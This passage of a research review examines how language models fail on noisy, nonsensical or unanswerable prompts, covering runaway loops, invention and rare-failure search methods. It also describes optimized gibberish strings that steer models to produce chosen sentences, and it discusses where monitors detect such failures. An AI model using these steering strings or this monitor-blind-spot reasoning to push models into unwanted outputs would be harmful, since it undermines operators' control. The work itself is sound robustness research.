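Random characters changed the continuations most, but random tokens were the hardest to predict. With random characters, NLL fell as the damage increased, so a monitor that tracked only NLL would rate the heavier damage as milder. NLL may have fallen because single characters are easier to guess than whole words.

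The kinds of damage also had different effects inside the network. Chan and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of its internal states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. At the higher damage rates, random characters and typos lowered this number in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other kind of damage did. Among GPT-2's 144 attention heads, those that continue earlier patterns tended to spread their attention more widely under all six kinds of damage. When the researchers restored the clean output of one head at a time, heads that copy tokens tended to undo the most damage, though this doesn't prove that copying was responsible.

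Each perturbation had a recognisable profile, but the profiles carried over only partly from one model family to the other. For instance, random tokens changed the intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2 than in Qwen, but raised GPT-2's NLL less. Perturbations with different internal profiles could still lead to the same few output states. Output divergence can't show whether they do, because a loop and a fluent passage on another subject could both score close to 1.

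### Two ways that damage passes through the layers

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, followed lighter damage from layer to layer. They used typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, swapped capitals, speech-like errors and homophones, mostly affecting 5% or 10% of characters. At each layer L they averaged the internal states over the whole text and compared the clean and damaged versions:

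LRD(L) = 1 − cos(h_clean, h_noisy).

This "layer-wise representation divergence" is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and increases with the angle between them. The recovery rate is the share of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the last layer. For example, if the divergence starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.06, the recovery rate is 40%.

The five models followed two patterns. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence started large and shrank with depth, with recovery rates between 21% and 60%. Labiosa and colleagues call this "spike-and-suppress". In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence started small and grew with depth, which they call "late-accumulation". Recovery in these models was at most 5%, except for homophones, where it was 35–40%. Late accumulation was stronger in larger models, across three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models. The shape of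 the curve hardly changed in the two models that the researchers tested on other tasks.

So the regularity depends more on the model than on the type of damage, and it doesn't indicate how many answers will go wrong. In a check with three other kinds of typo, Llama-3's final divergence was about five times Phi-3.5's, yet Llama-3 kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%.

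Repair worked best in earlier layers than the ones that changed most. When Labiosa and colleagues swapped in the clean internal state at a single layer, they rescued the most answers in the early layers of Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the two models where the method was most reliable. But failed and surviving questions became distinguishable mainly in the deep layers. A monitor that reads only the deep layers might therefore detect a failure long after its cause.

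Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, came closer to predicting individual failures, though they reworded exam questions instead of adding noise. Their risk score combines three numbers: how far the model scored the right answer above the alternatives before the rewording, how far the rewording moved the model's internal state, and how much certain later layers amplified the difference. On questions and types of rewording left out of the fitting, the score ranked a rewording that caused an error above a harmless one about 95% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 4 31B.

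This suggests that different rewordings cause errors in a similar way. But the errors were unstable. When a later experiment with Qwen presented the answer options in four orders, 28 of the 32 rewordings that caused an error did so in only one order, and none did in all four. Vulnerability can therefore be predictable even if the model doesn't settle into a lasting failure state.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

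Suppose 100 damaged requests each ask for ten facts, and the score is the share of facts a model gets right. Model A answers 70 requests perfectly and loops on the other 30. Model B replies sensibly to all 100 but gets three facts wrong in each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect replies | 70 | 0 |
| Replies with seven of ten facts right | 0 | 100 |
| Loops | 30 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | (70 × 100% + 30 × 0%) / 100 = 70% | (100 × 70%) / 100 = 70% |

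Both models have the same average, but only Model A has a separate failure state. A loop detector would catch all of Model A's failures and none of Model B's.

All-or-nothing marking would distinguish these two models, since Model A would score 70% and Model B zero, but it would not distinguish Model A from a model that refused 30 requests or one that invented answers to them. Arithmetic benchmarks usually mark answers this way. Qwen3-30B got 59% of fully shuffled problems wrong, and in each case it could have looped, asked for clarification or carefully solved a misread version of the problem.

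Average accuracy can also decline smoothly even if the model fails abruptly on each problem. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell fairly evenly as Zhuo and colleagues shuffled more words, but the model may have failed abruptly on each problem at a different noise level. If ten problems each go from right to wrong at a different level, average accuracy falls in ten equal steps. To distinguish abrupt failures from gradual ones, researchers would have to track each problem across the noise levels and sample several replies at each level.

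Even the accuracy figure can be wrong if the scoring program misclassifies replies. Labiosa and colleagues tested a small trained add-on that seemed to raise Phi-3.5's accuracy on damaged problems by 7.3 points. Their program stopped replies after 100 tokens and counted unfinished working as empty, which favoured versions of the model that wrote less. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same add-on lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Counting empty replies under the 100-token limit would therefore have suggested a failure state that the test itself had mostly produced.

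Some evidence exists on what kinds of errors models make, but it comes from other kinds of perturbation. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages with unusual rules to five models or model settings, and collected 50 outputs for each rule. Many outputs moved in the direction the rules required, but familiar-looking text still had a strong influence. Wrong answers may therefore tend to revert towards ordinary language, which would be a recognisable mode of failure. This reading is tentative because the experiment was designed to show that models can follow such rules, not to classify their mistakes.

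*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) counted kinds of error at increasing severity, but it disturbed a model's internal layers instead of its input. As the model's output probabilities became more even, it first replaced correct answers with words of related meaning, and then produced made-up words or nothing. The order was the same whether early, middle or late layers were disturbed.

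## Sampling studies: prompts that contain no readable request

A fully shuffled arithmetic problem still contains a request that a model may recover. If a prompt never contained one, the model's training should determine most of what it writes, so default responses ought to be easiest to see with such prompts. Two large-scale studies from 2026 sampled outputs under these conditions. One sent chat models strings of unrelated tokens and looked for replies that didn't end. The other gave them a few neutral words to continue. Both found repetition loops, at rates that varied widely between models. Other work, however, has found specially selected strings that no human can read but that make a model write something specific and sensible.

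### From random numbers to nonsense prompts

Eshra and colleagues wanted to know how probable a runaway reply is, which only makes sense for a fixed way of drawing prompts. Their method, called RareTrap and published in September 2026, draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and turns them into a prompt of 40 tokens. It uses embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. For each position ℓ in the prompt, RareTrap computes a point in the space of embeddings,

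e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^{1/2} Q R_ℓ z,

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest to it. Here z is the list of 200 random numbers. R_ℓ rotates that list differently for each position, Q places the result in the larger embedding space, C^{1/2} stretches it in the directions in which real embeddings vary most, and μ is the average embedding. RareTrap chooses Q and the rotations at random once and then keeps them, so the same 200 numbers always give the same prompt.

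The embeddings may come from the tested model or from another one. Either way, RareTrap converts the 40 tokens into text, and the tested model splits that text again with its own tokenizer. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with greedy decoding. Each prompt therefore had one fixed reply, and the probability of a failure was the share of random draws that led to it.

They looked for two failures. Over-generation meant a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, with generation capped at 20,003. Degenerate repetition meant a score of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

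### Reaching rare failures in steps

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a random test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss it. RareTrap uses subset simulation, an engineering technique, to approach such failures through a series of milder ones.

Take Qwen3-14B, with prompts built from the embeddings of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 330 tokens. RareTrap kept the 100 prompts behind those replies and repeatedly made small changes to their random numbers, until it had a new set of 1,000. If a change led to a reply of under 330 tokens, the method rejected it and counted the previous prompt again. In the new set, the longest tenth of the replies had at least 562 tokens, so RareTrap repeated the procedure from there. In the third set, 39.4% of the replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is the product of the three shares:

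0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.00394, or about 0.4%.

This took 2,800 replies. The same number of replies to purely random prompts would have included about 11 runaway replies, so the gain here was modest. It is much larger for failures ten or a hundred times rarer.

The researchers compared RareTrap with plain random sampling in four cases. The average of five RareTrap runs fell within the margin of error each time, but the researchers don't claim that estimates far below the range they checked are accurate. When a failure is common enough that at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produce it, RareTrap reports that share and skips the later steps.

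### The repetition score

The score depends on how many short sequences of tokens are new:

r = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄.

D₂ is the number of distinct two-token sequences in the reply divided by the total number of two-token sequences, and D₃ and D₄ are the same for three and four tokens. If no two-token sequence repeats, all three shares are 1 and the score is 0. If each share is about 0.215, their product is about 0.0099 and the score just reaches 0.99. The score rises quickly with repetition because the shares are multiplied, so even a reply with shares of 0.5 scores 0.875.

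A high score doesn't mean that the model is stuck. Suppose a model writes a sentence of ten different tokens five times in a row and then stops. The 50 tokens contain 49 pairs, 48 triples and 47 quadruples, with only ten distinct ones of each kind, so

r = 1 − (10/49) × (10/48) × (10/47) ≈ 0.991.

That short reply would count as degenerate. But if a model writes non-repeating text for the first quarter of a long reply and loops for the rest, each share is about 0.25 and the score is only about 0.984, so the reply would not count even if the loop never ended.

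Both situations nearly occurred in the experiment. GPT-OSS-20B repeated one word for most of a 636-token reply and scored 0.991, but still ended with a polite request for clarification. Qwen3.5-9B repeated the same sentence pattern with changing words until it reached the cap of 20,003 tokens, but scored 0.9899, just under the threshold.

### How often the models failed to stop

The table gives the estimates for eight of the models, with prompts from two sources.

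| Tested model | At least 20,000 tokens, prompts from own embeddings | At least 20,000 tokens, prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition of at least 0.99, prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
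| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% | 0.61% |

Two newer models also ran past 20,000 tokens on prompts from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3.8-27B did so on 7.2% of the prompts and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning on 0.13%. Every model had runaway replies, but the rate depended heavily on the model, so nonsense alone is clearly not enough to cause one.

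Phi-4-reasoning ran past the threshold on all 200 prompts from each source. This model also writes at length when the task is clear. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), it used 4,837 tokens to add up a short list of numbers, while the ordinary Phi-4 used 272, and both got the sum right. Greedy decoding may also have contributed. Eshra and colleagues used it, although Microsoft, which makes Phi-4-reasoning, instructs users to sample at a temperature of 0.8. NVIDIA warns on its *Qwen3 8B Instruct* page that greedy decoding can cause endless repetitions when that model's reasoning mode is on. A rerun at the recommended settings could show how much of the 100% comes from the prompts. But greedy decoding doesn't always produce runaway replies, since Qwen3-14B rarely had any.

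The source of the prompts mattered almost as much as the model. Nemotron-Nano-9B failed on more than half of the prompts built from its own embeddings, but on fewer than one in a hundred of those from Qwen3-0.6B. Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B failed more often on the prompts from Qwen3-0.6B than on those built from their own embeddings. Qwen3-14B, which has the same vocabulary as Qwen3-0.6B, failed at nearly the same rate on both.

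The results also depended on how the embeddings were made. In one comparison, Eshra and colleagues kept the random numbers but replaced the careful mapping with a plain random one, which produces a different kind of nonsense. The median reply length fell from the cap to 592 tokens for Nemotron-Nano-9B but rose from 70 to 125 for OLMo-3-7B.

Longer nonsense prompts did not consistently cause more failures. With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the failure rate of the DeepSeek model rose from 13.5% to 26% as the prompt grew from 20 tokens to 80, while that of Qwen3-14B fell from about 1% to less than 0.1%. These figures therefore compare models on a fixed set of strings and are not general failure rates for gibberish. Eshra and colleagues also warn against treating them as estimates of failure rates in everyday use.

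### Two commercial models

Eshra and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, this time measuring only length. They used the providers' default sampling, so randomness in word choice also affected the results. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on about 0.03% at high effort. At medium effort, it reached a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens on about 0.02%.

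When GPT-5.4 reached the cap, the user nearly always saw nothing, because hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens. This also happens with clear tasks. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark of questions about very long texts, reports that Google's interface for its Gemini models returned no text if the reasoning exceeded the limit, so the reply automatically scored zero. These empty replies are produced by the interface and the cap, and an outside observer can't tell from them whether GPT-5.4 was looping, drifting aimlessly or doing sensible work that it hadn't finished.

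For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most common outcome was a block by the provider's safety filter, which stopped 73% of the initial prompts. As RareTrap moved towards longer replies, it selected for prompts that passed the filter, and the blocked share fell to about 30%. If we treat the blocked prompts as harmless, the rate of runaway replies among the 27% of initial prompts that passed is about 0.03% ÷ 0.27, or a little over 0.1%. That is still low, but the filter, rather than the model, may explain some of the difference from GPT-5.4.

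### What the runaway replies look like

Eshra and colleagues chose the dozen or so replies they print as illustrations, so these don't show how common each pattern is. They also chose them from replies that were extremely long or repetitive, a group that would hardly have included a brief refusal or a short invented answer.

In several replies, the model wrote that it should stop but kept going. The DeepSeek model tried to identify the characters in its prompt one by one and mixed up the code for a full stop with those for a semicolon and an equals sign. It wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, then continued for about 18,000 more tokens. GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it was stuck, proposed a way forward, and soon repeated in the same words that it was stuck. In another GPT-OSS reply, one candidate state led into another. The prompt contained a sexual term by chance, and the model repeatedly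 checked whether a content rule applied before ending with a stock refusal.

Readable but defective questions can have a similar effect. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models often detect early that a question lacks necessary information, but then keep generating self-doubt and speculation about what the user meant.

Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote that it should ask the user for clarification, which was a sensible default. It then reasoned that the user might still expect an answer, and analysed possible file corruption and text encodings until it reached the cap. Qwen3.5-9B wrote out a request for clarification and declared it final. Then it decided to shorten the text, added an offer of help, declared the new version final, and started again. Both models had learned a default response in training but failed to end their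 reasoning and send it.

Some replies repeated a pattern while the words changed. Qwen3.5-9B repeatedly generated a question about whether to mention that it could write a certain thing, followed each time by a decision not to. It went through more than 370 items, starting with code and stories and moving on to dragons, prayer and parts of the body. Mistral-7B instead filled its reply with both sides of an invented conversation about American history. That text is closer to fluent invention than to a loop, though a count of long replies would group both kinds of output together.

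In the most extreme pattern, the model wrote a single symbol over and over. OLMo-3-7B first correctly described the prompt as text that looked encoded. It then copied one Korean syllable thousands of times, switched to a lion emoji and repeated that up to the cap. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning repeated an Arabic character that was not in its prompt. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* also reports that some reasoning models repeated one character endlessly on arithmetic tasks, so the pattern doesn't require a nonsense prompt.

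A reply could also recover from repetition. Qwen3-14B produced nearly 15,000 tokens, mostly repeating a marker for calling outside software, and then offered to help with any questions. One reply by Nemotron-3.5-Lightning repeated itself heavily for most of the reasoning but ended with a clear and concise answer. In another, sound reasoning led to a good request for clarification, but the answer then got stuck repeating the code for a musical flat sign. A researcher who read only the answers would have missed the repetition in the first Nemotron reply and the sound reasoning in the second.

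### Whether runaway replies are a separate state

Ordinary replies in the experiment were short, with medians under plain random sampling of 66 tokens for OLMo-3-7B, 329 for GPT-OSS-20B and 386 for Nemotron-Nano-9B. Runaway replies piled up at 20,003 tokens. This pile does not establish a clean split between the two groups, because a cap stops all longer replies at the same point and would create a pile even if reply lengths spread out smoothly. The repetition score has the same problem. It cannot exceed 1, and any loop approaches 1 if it continues for long enough, so very different loops end up with nearly the same score.

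Replies between ordinary length and the cap are more informative, because there should be few of them if runaway replies are a separate state. RareTrap's last step can be used to check this, since it measures the share of replies above the last threshold that reached 20,000 tokens. The figures below follow from the published estimates for prompts from Qwen3-0.6B.

| Tested model | Last threshold, in tokens | Share of replies above it that reached 20,000 |
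|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 1,267 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,839 | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7,070 | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | 562 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,425 | 18% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1,336 | 16% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 3,652 | 13% |

Replies from Nemotron-Nano-9B and Mistral-7B fall into two separate groups, ordinary and runaway. Almost every reply that passed one or two thousand tokens continued to the cap. The gap is much less pronounced for GPT-OSS-20B. More than four in five of its replies above 1,425 tokens stopped before 20,000, and the middle half of the new replies in that set ranged from 1,890 to 11,044 tokens. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differ between models, and many of the prompts in the last set are variations on a few earlier ones. Still, the split seems to be a property of some models and not of language models in general.

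Raising the cap tests whether the runaway replies would have ended soon after 20,000 tokens. With a threshold of 100,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model still failed on 11.5% of 200 prompts, compared with 16% at 20,000. For OLMo-3-7B, with prompts from its own embeddings, a threshold of 65,000 lowered the rate only from 0.39% to 0.23%. The estimates for Nemotron-Nano-9B and Qwen3-14B rose to 1.5% and 0.76%. These increases must reflect imprecise estimates, because any reply that reaches a higher threshold has also reached 20,000 tokens. Despite this noise, most runaway replies apparently continued for as long as the cap allowed, which is good evidence of persistence. Studies of repetition provide better evidence about why a loop sustains itself.

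RareTrap does not establish whether the models' responses converge on a few types. Most of the models usually responded to nonsense with a short reply, but nobody sorted the thousands of short replies, so they may have been requests for clarification, guesses about the encoding, refusals or inventions.

### Bare openings without a chat template

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (February 2026), Kwon and Zou used a much gentler perturbation. They wrote 36 short openings that don't name a subject or a task, such as "Actually," or "This article presents", including some made up only of punctuation. They left out the chat template and had 16 models from four families continue the text for up to 4,096 tokens, sampling at temperature 1 and excluding the least likely tokens at each step. This produced 256,000 outputs.

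Most outputs were coherent, and they covered a wide range of subjects, but their content differed by model family. Just over half of the outputs from GPT-OSS concerned programming or mathematics. Llama models wrote more fiction and psychology, DeepSeek models wrote more about religion than the others did, and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. These differences probably come from training. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that small models given no prompt, or only a neutral instruction, wrote text more similar to their training documents than models that continued a given passage.

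The default of a model without a template can therefore be a broad mixture of the kinds of document it learned to write, rather than a single stock answer. The theory of the optimal constant would suggest this if we apply it to whole texts. A monitor built for that model could recognise the mixture, but it would need more than one output. Kwon and Zou trained a simple classifier to identify the source of individual outputs, and it identified the right model family 80% of the time but the right model only half the time.

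Loops were less common but much more uniform. Kwon and Zou called an output degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. By this definition, 6.8% of the outputs were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Since the decoder picked tokens at random, greedy decoding can't explain these loops.

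More than 96% of the degenerate outputs continued to the token limit. This suggests that loops rarely end on their own, but a limit of 4,096 tokens is too low to prove it. The limit may also affect the comparison between families. Loops began after about 3,000 characters on average in DeepSeek outputs, but after more than 6,000 in those of Qwen and GPT-OSS, so a higher limit would probably raise the looping rates most in families whose loops begin late. Model size also complicates the comparison, because both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while the seven Qwen models range from 7 billion to 480 billion.

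The repeated text also varied by model family. Polite phrases such as "let me know" appeared in more than a quarter of the degenerate outputs from Qwen and GPT-OSS, but in 0.6% of those from DeepSeek. In GPT-OSS, three formatting fragments accounted for about 60% of the repeated phrases. Llama models sometimes repeated links to social media accounts, and at least one output contained links to real personal pages. Although the loops had a common form, their wording differed enough that a monitor that searched for particular phrases would have to be rebuilt for each family.

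The definition misses some failures, such as Qwen3.5-9B's list of 370 things it could write, in which no phrase recurs exactly five times in a row. Kwon and Zou also excluded 3.8% of the outputs because the model that assigned subjects failed or could not classify them. If there was incoherent drift, much of it may have been in that group.

### Why the template brings back requests for clarification

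When Kwon and Zou put the same kind of opening inside the standard chat template, models often responded with a short question. Given "Let's think step by step", for example, a model might ask what the user would like to think through. Without a template, these words are the beginning of a document, and the most likely continuation is the rest of that document. The template marks them as a complete message from a user who is waiting for a reply. Chat training contains many such messages and rewards finding out what the user wants, so a question becomes a likely reply.

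*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which used chat models to continue passages from books and newspapers, describes a related effect. Unless instructed to continue the passage, the models tended to analyse or summarise it, or to answer questions about it.

The template also makes outputs from different models more alike. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also wrote about mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Even when the request is clear, then, outputs converge partly because of chat training and the format that activates it.

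This makes the RareTrap examples more puzzling. Those models received their prompts through their usual interfaces, and several drafted a suitable request for clarification, yet some replies still ran to the cap. Nobody has measured how often the template leads a model to answer gibberish with a request for clarification that reaches the user. Kwon and Zou report only that this happened often for their readable openings.

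### Nonsense that produces meaningful replies

Some unreadable prompts give a model substantial information about what to write, contrary to the assumption in the discussion above. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token strings that look like gibberish but make a model write a particular sentence. They used 800 target sentences from encyclopaedia articles, news headlines, emails and a collection of toxic texts, and tested two sizes each of the older chat models Vicuna and Llama 2. The smaller Vicuna model reproduced 66% of the encyclopaedia sentences exactly. The larger Llama 2 model reproduced 30% of them and 13% of the headlines.

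Completely random strings usually produced a stock reply that the question made no sense instead. The effective strings were no more natural than random ones by the usual measure of how improbable a text is, but the two kinds formed separate groups in the model's internal states. Part of the explanation is that the effective strings contained hints. Those for encyclopaedia sentences often included fragments such as "wiki", even though the target sentences never did. On average, about two of a string's 20 tokens also occurred in the target.

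Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of the effective strings from working, and removing all punctuation stopped 97%. Random corruption is therefore very unlikely to produce such a string, and most gibberish may still lead to a few defaults. But a model can sometimes use text that humans can't read. Cherepanova and Zou counted only whether the target sentence still appeared, so it is unknown whether the strings that stopped working produced the stock reply or something else.

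*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) studied irrelevant instructions placed before ordinary exam questions. Most were readable and off-topic, but one experiment used gibberish with only enough English to specify the answer format. The researchers looked for versions that would raise accuracy, cause wrong answers or make the model always choose option A, and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions.

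For Qwen3.5-27B, the best gibberish instruction gave 55% correct answers, about the same as the best readable but irrelevant one. The best of several standard prompts gave 41%. On two smaller models, gibberish did worse than the best standard prompt or the readable alternative. It also seemed to make the small models answer wrongly, with error rates of up to 83%, but blind guessing would already be wrong 75% of the time. Gibberish was worse at forcing one specific answer. Qwen3.5-27B chose option A 57% of the time with gibberish and almost 100% with a readable irrelevant instruction. So in this experiment, gibberish could shift a model's general behaviour but gave much less control over the exact answer than the strings in *Talking Nonsense* did.

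In these tests, the exam question stayed intact, so the prompts still contained a clear request alongside the gibberish. The effects also seem to depend on the model, since most of the readable irrelevant instructions that Batorski and colleagues found for one model worked poorly on others. If the same is true of gibberish, a string that is only noise to one model may make another more likely to give a particular kind of reply. This could help explain why RareTrap's failure rates changed so much with the source of the prompts.

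## Experiments that push models past what they know

Gibberish gives a model almost no usable information, and a clear question with no answer can have a similar effect. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi and colleagues use such questions to argue that repetition, degenerate text and invention are all fallbacks for missing knowledge and that they appear in a fixed order. Weak models repeat themselves and stronger ones invent facts, while a single long reply goes from correct facts to invented ones and then to repetition. A fixed order would be good evidence that failures fall into a few regular states, but the measures behind it are less decisive than they look. The ordering by strength also fits newer models poorly.

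### Asking for more answers than exist

The prompts came from four datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Example | Where knowledge runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaFacts | 95 questions | 25 colours in the Olympic rings | Only five exist |
| QAMPARI | 100 questions | 25 manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami | The answers are real but often obscure |
| FakeQAMPARI | The QAMPARI questions with new names | 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura | The artist doesn't exist |
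| BioGeneration | 125 people at five levels of fame | A biography of Harrison Ford | The model knows little about the obscure people |

Each list prompt was the opening of a document that introduced a list of 25 items and ended with "1." on a new line, for the model to continue. A program then labelled each item as correct or invented the first time it appeared, and as repeated after that.

In one reply to the request for 25 planets, the model listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the last twelve places by repeating four of those five. The program labelled the five as inventions, although all of them exist and astronomers once counted them as planets, so an "invention" in these lists can be a nearly correct answer.

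Ivgi and colleagues tested Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Most were base models, and most of the experiments used greedy decoding.

### Stronger models repeat less and invent more

Pythia gives the cleanest comparison across model sizes because its eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data. On TriviaFacts, larger models gave more correct answers, more invented answers and fewer repetitions. On questions about made-up subjects, about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters were invented, compared with over 30% for larger models.

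Longer training had the same effect. Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated items after its first few billion training tokens, and invented more as training continued. Training on instructions also made models repeat less and invent more. The chat version of Llama 3 70B was an exception. It often stopped early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer answers of every kind.

This trade-off arises partly because the list has a fixed length. If it has 25 places and no correct answers, a model that repeats less must invent more unless it abandons the list. The prompt also states that 25 items exist, and a base model is unlikely to contradict the document it is continuing.

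Ivgi and colleagues removed the requested number of items from the TriviaFacts prompts to reduce the pressure to keep listing answers. As Pythia models got larger, the average number of repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. So the shift from repetition to invention doesn't depend on asking for 25 items, though base models still rarely ended a list when they ran out of answers.

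The researchers also tried to teach the models to stop instead of inventing answers. They showed base models three short lists, each ending when the answers ran out and followed by a new subject. Pythia and OLMo changed little, but Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often followed the example, leaving up to 20 of the 25 places empty on average. Instructing chat models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more. The paper concludes that these fallbacks are unavoidable in current models. The Llama 3 result does not fit that conclusion well, because three examples were enough to make stopping much more common.

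### The order within a single reply

For Pythia-12B, nearly every TriviaFacts list began with correct answers, moved on to inventions and ended in repetition. To measure this, Ivgi and colleagues gave each item a number f, which is 3 for correct, 2 for invented and 1 for repeated. The ShiftScore is the share of steps from one item to the next that fit the predicted order, meaning that the number doesn't rise:

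ShiftScore = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ 1[f_{i+1} ≤ f_i].

Here n is the number of items, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The paper prints the inequality the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would give the top score to the reverse order.

The planet list has eight correct items, then five invented ones, then twelve repetitions. All 24 steps from one item to the next fit the expected order, so the list scores 1. Shuffling the same labels at random gives an average score of about 0.67.

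To test this comparison for significance across many lists, the researchers averaged the scores of 1,000 random shuffles for each list. They then compared the real scores with these averages using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸ for each of 14 models on each of three sets of lists.

The order is clearly not random, but the test doesn't show that it is the predicted one. A planet list in exactly the reverse order would score 22/24, or about 0.92, which is also well above the shuffled average. Any arrangement that keeps like labels together scores high. The paper also reports that the test statistic was always positive, but this statistic can't be negative, so a positive value is not evidence of direction.

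Part of the order follows from the definition of a repetition. A real list cannot begin with a repetition, while a shuffled one can. Even a model that picked every item at random from a small pool would repeat more towards the end, because fewer items would remain unused. The move from correct answers to inventions is more informative because nothing in the labels requires it, although a model can't give a sixth correct answer to a question that has only five.

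Results on longer prose partly support that move. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the claims were correct in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. Accuracy was two to three percentage points higher when the model divided the same number of words between two topics than when it wrote about only one. This suggests that GPT-4o uses its most reliable facts first and has fewer left as it writes more on a topic.

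The same experiments suggest that invention does not tend to persist. A false claim made the next claim only slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no effect on claims after that. When Zhao and colleagues put a false statement into the first sentence, accuracy in the second fell by only half a percentage point, and later sentences were no worse. GPT-4o could evidently make something up and then return to the facts, which a model in a repetition loop usually does not do.

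Correct and invented claims also alternate in a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky that Llama 3 8B wrote and Ivgi and colleagues print in full. The scoring program, FActScore, accepted eight claims in a row, rejected the next three and accepted the six after that. The text settled into repetition only later. One of the rejected claims, that *The OA* is a Netflix series, is true. FActScore checks claims against a single encyclopaedia page, and in a test by Zhao and colleagues it agreed with human checkers on only 70% of claims.

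### A gradual slide or a sudden switch

The three labels can only show jumps, because an item is either a repetition or it isn't. They also leave out degenerate text, the supposed middle step between invention and exact repetition. Ivgi and colleagues therefore introduced a finer measure for the biographies:

DiversityScore = number of different tokens / total number of tokens.

Suppose each word and full stop is one token. "The river is long." has five tokens, all different, so it scores 5/5, or 1. If the model writes the sentence three times, the text has 15 tokens but still only five different ones, so it scores 5/15, or about 0.33.

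Encyclopaedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for diversity. The models' biographies lost diversity much faster, and the weaker models' scores fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Because the decline was smooth, the researchers concluded that the text degenerates continuously rather than through a sudden phase change.

This seems to contradict the ordering within lists. Long blocks of one label look like separate states, while a smooth decline suggests that there are no boundaries between them. But the DiversityScore would decline smoothly even if the model switched abruptly. Suppose a biography contains 75 different tokens in its first 100, which is normal for human writing, and then the model starts repeating one of its sentences exactly:

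| Total tokens | Different tokens | DiversityScore |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 125 | 75 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 75 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 75 | 0.25 |

The switch happened at one point, but the score changes gradually because it always includes the healthy text from the beginning. Averaging over many biographies would smooth the curve further, as it does with accuracy scores.

A better test would calculate the score separately for each reply, over only the last 50 tokens or so. The score would drop sharply if the model abruptly started looping and decline slowly if the text degenerated gradually. Ivgi and colleagues have published their outputs, so others could run this test without generating new text. Until someone does, their data support a usual order of failures but don't show whether the boundaries between them are sharp.

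A single scale of rising uncertainty may also be too simple to describe these failures. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tracked uncertainty token by token while models reasoned, and distinguished failures in which a model commits early to a wrong path from failures in which it remains uncertain.

### Randomness, and what comes after the list

At higher sampling temperatures, Pythia-12B repeated itself less but invented more and gave fewer correct answers. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at a temperature of 1 picks a different token almost half the time. Loosening the cut-off in top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, produced the same trade-off.

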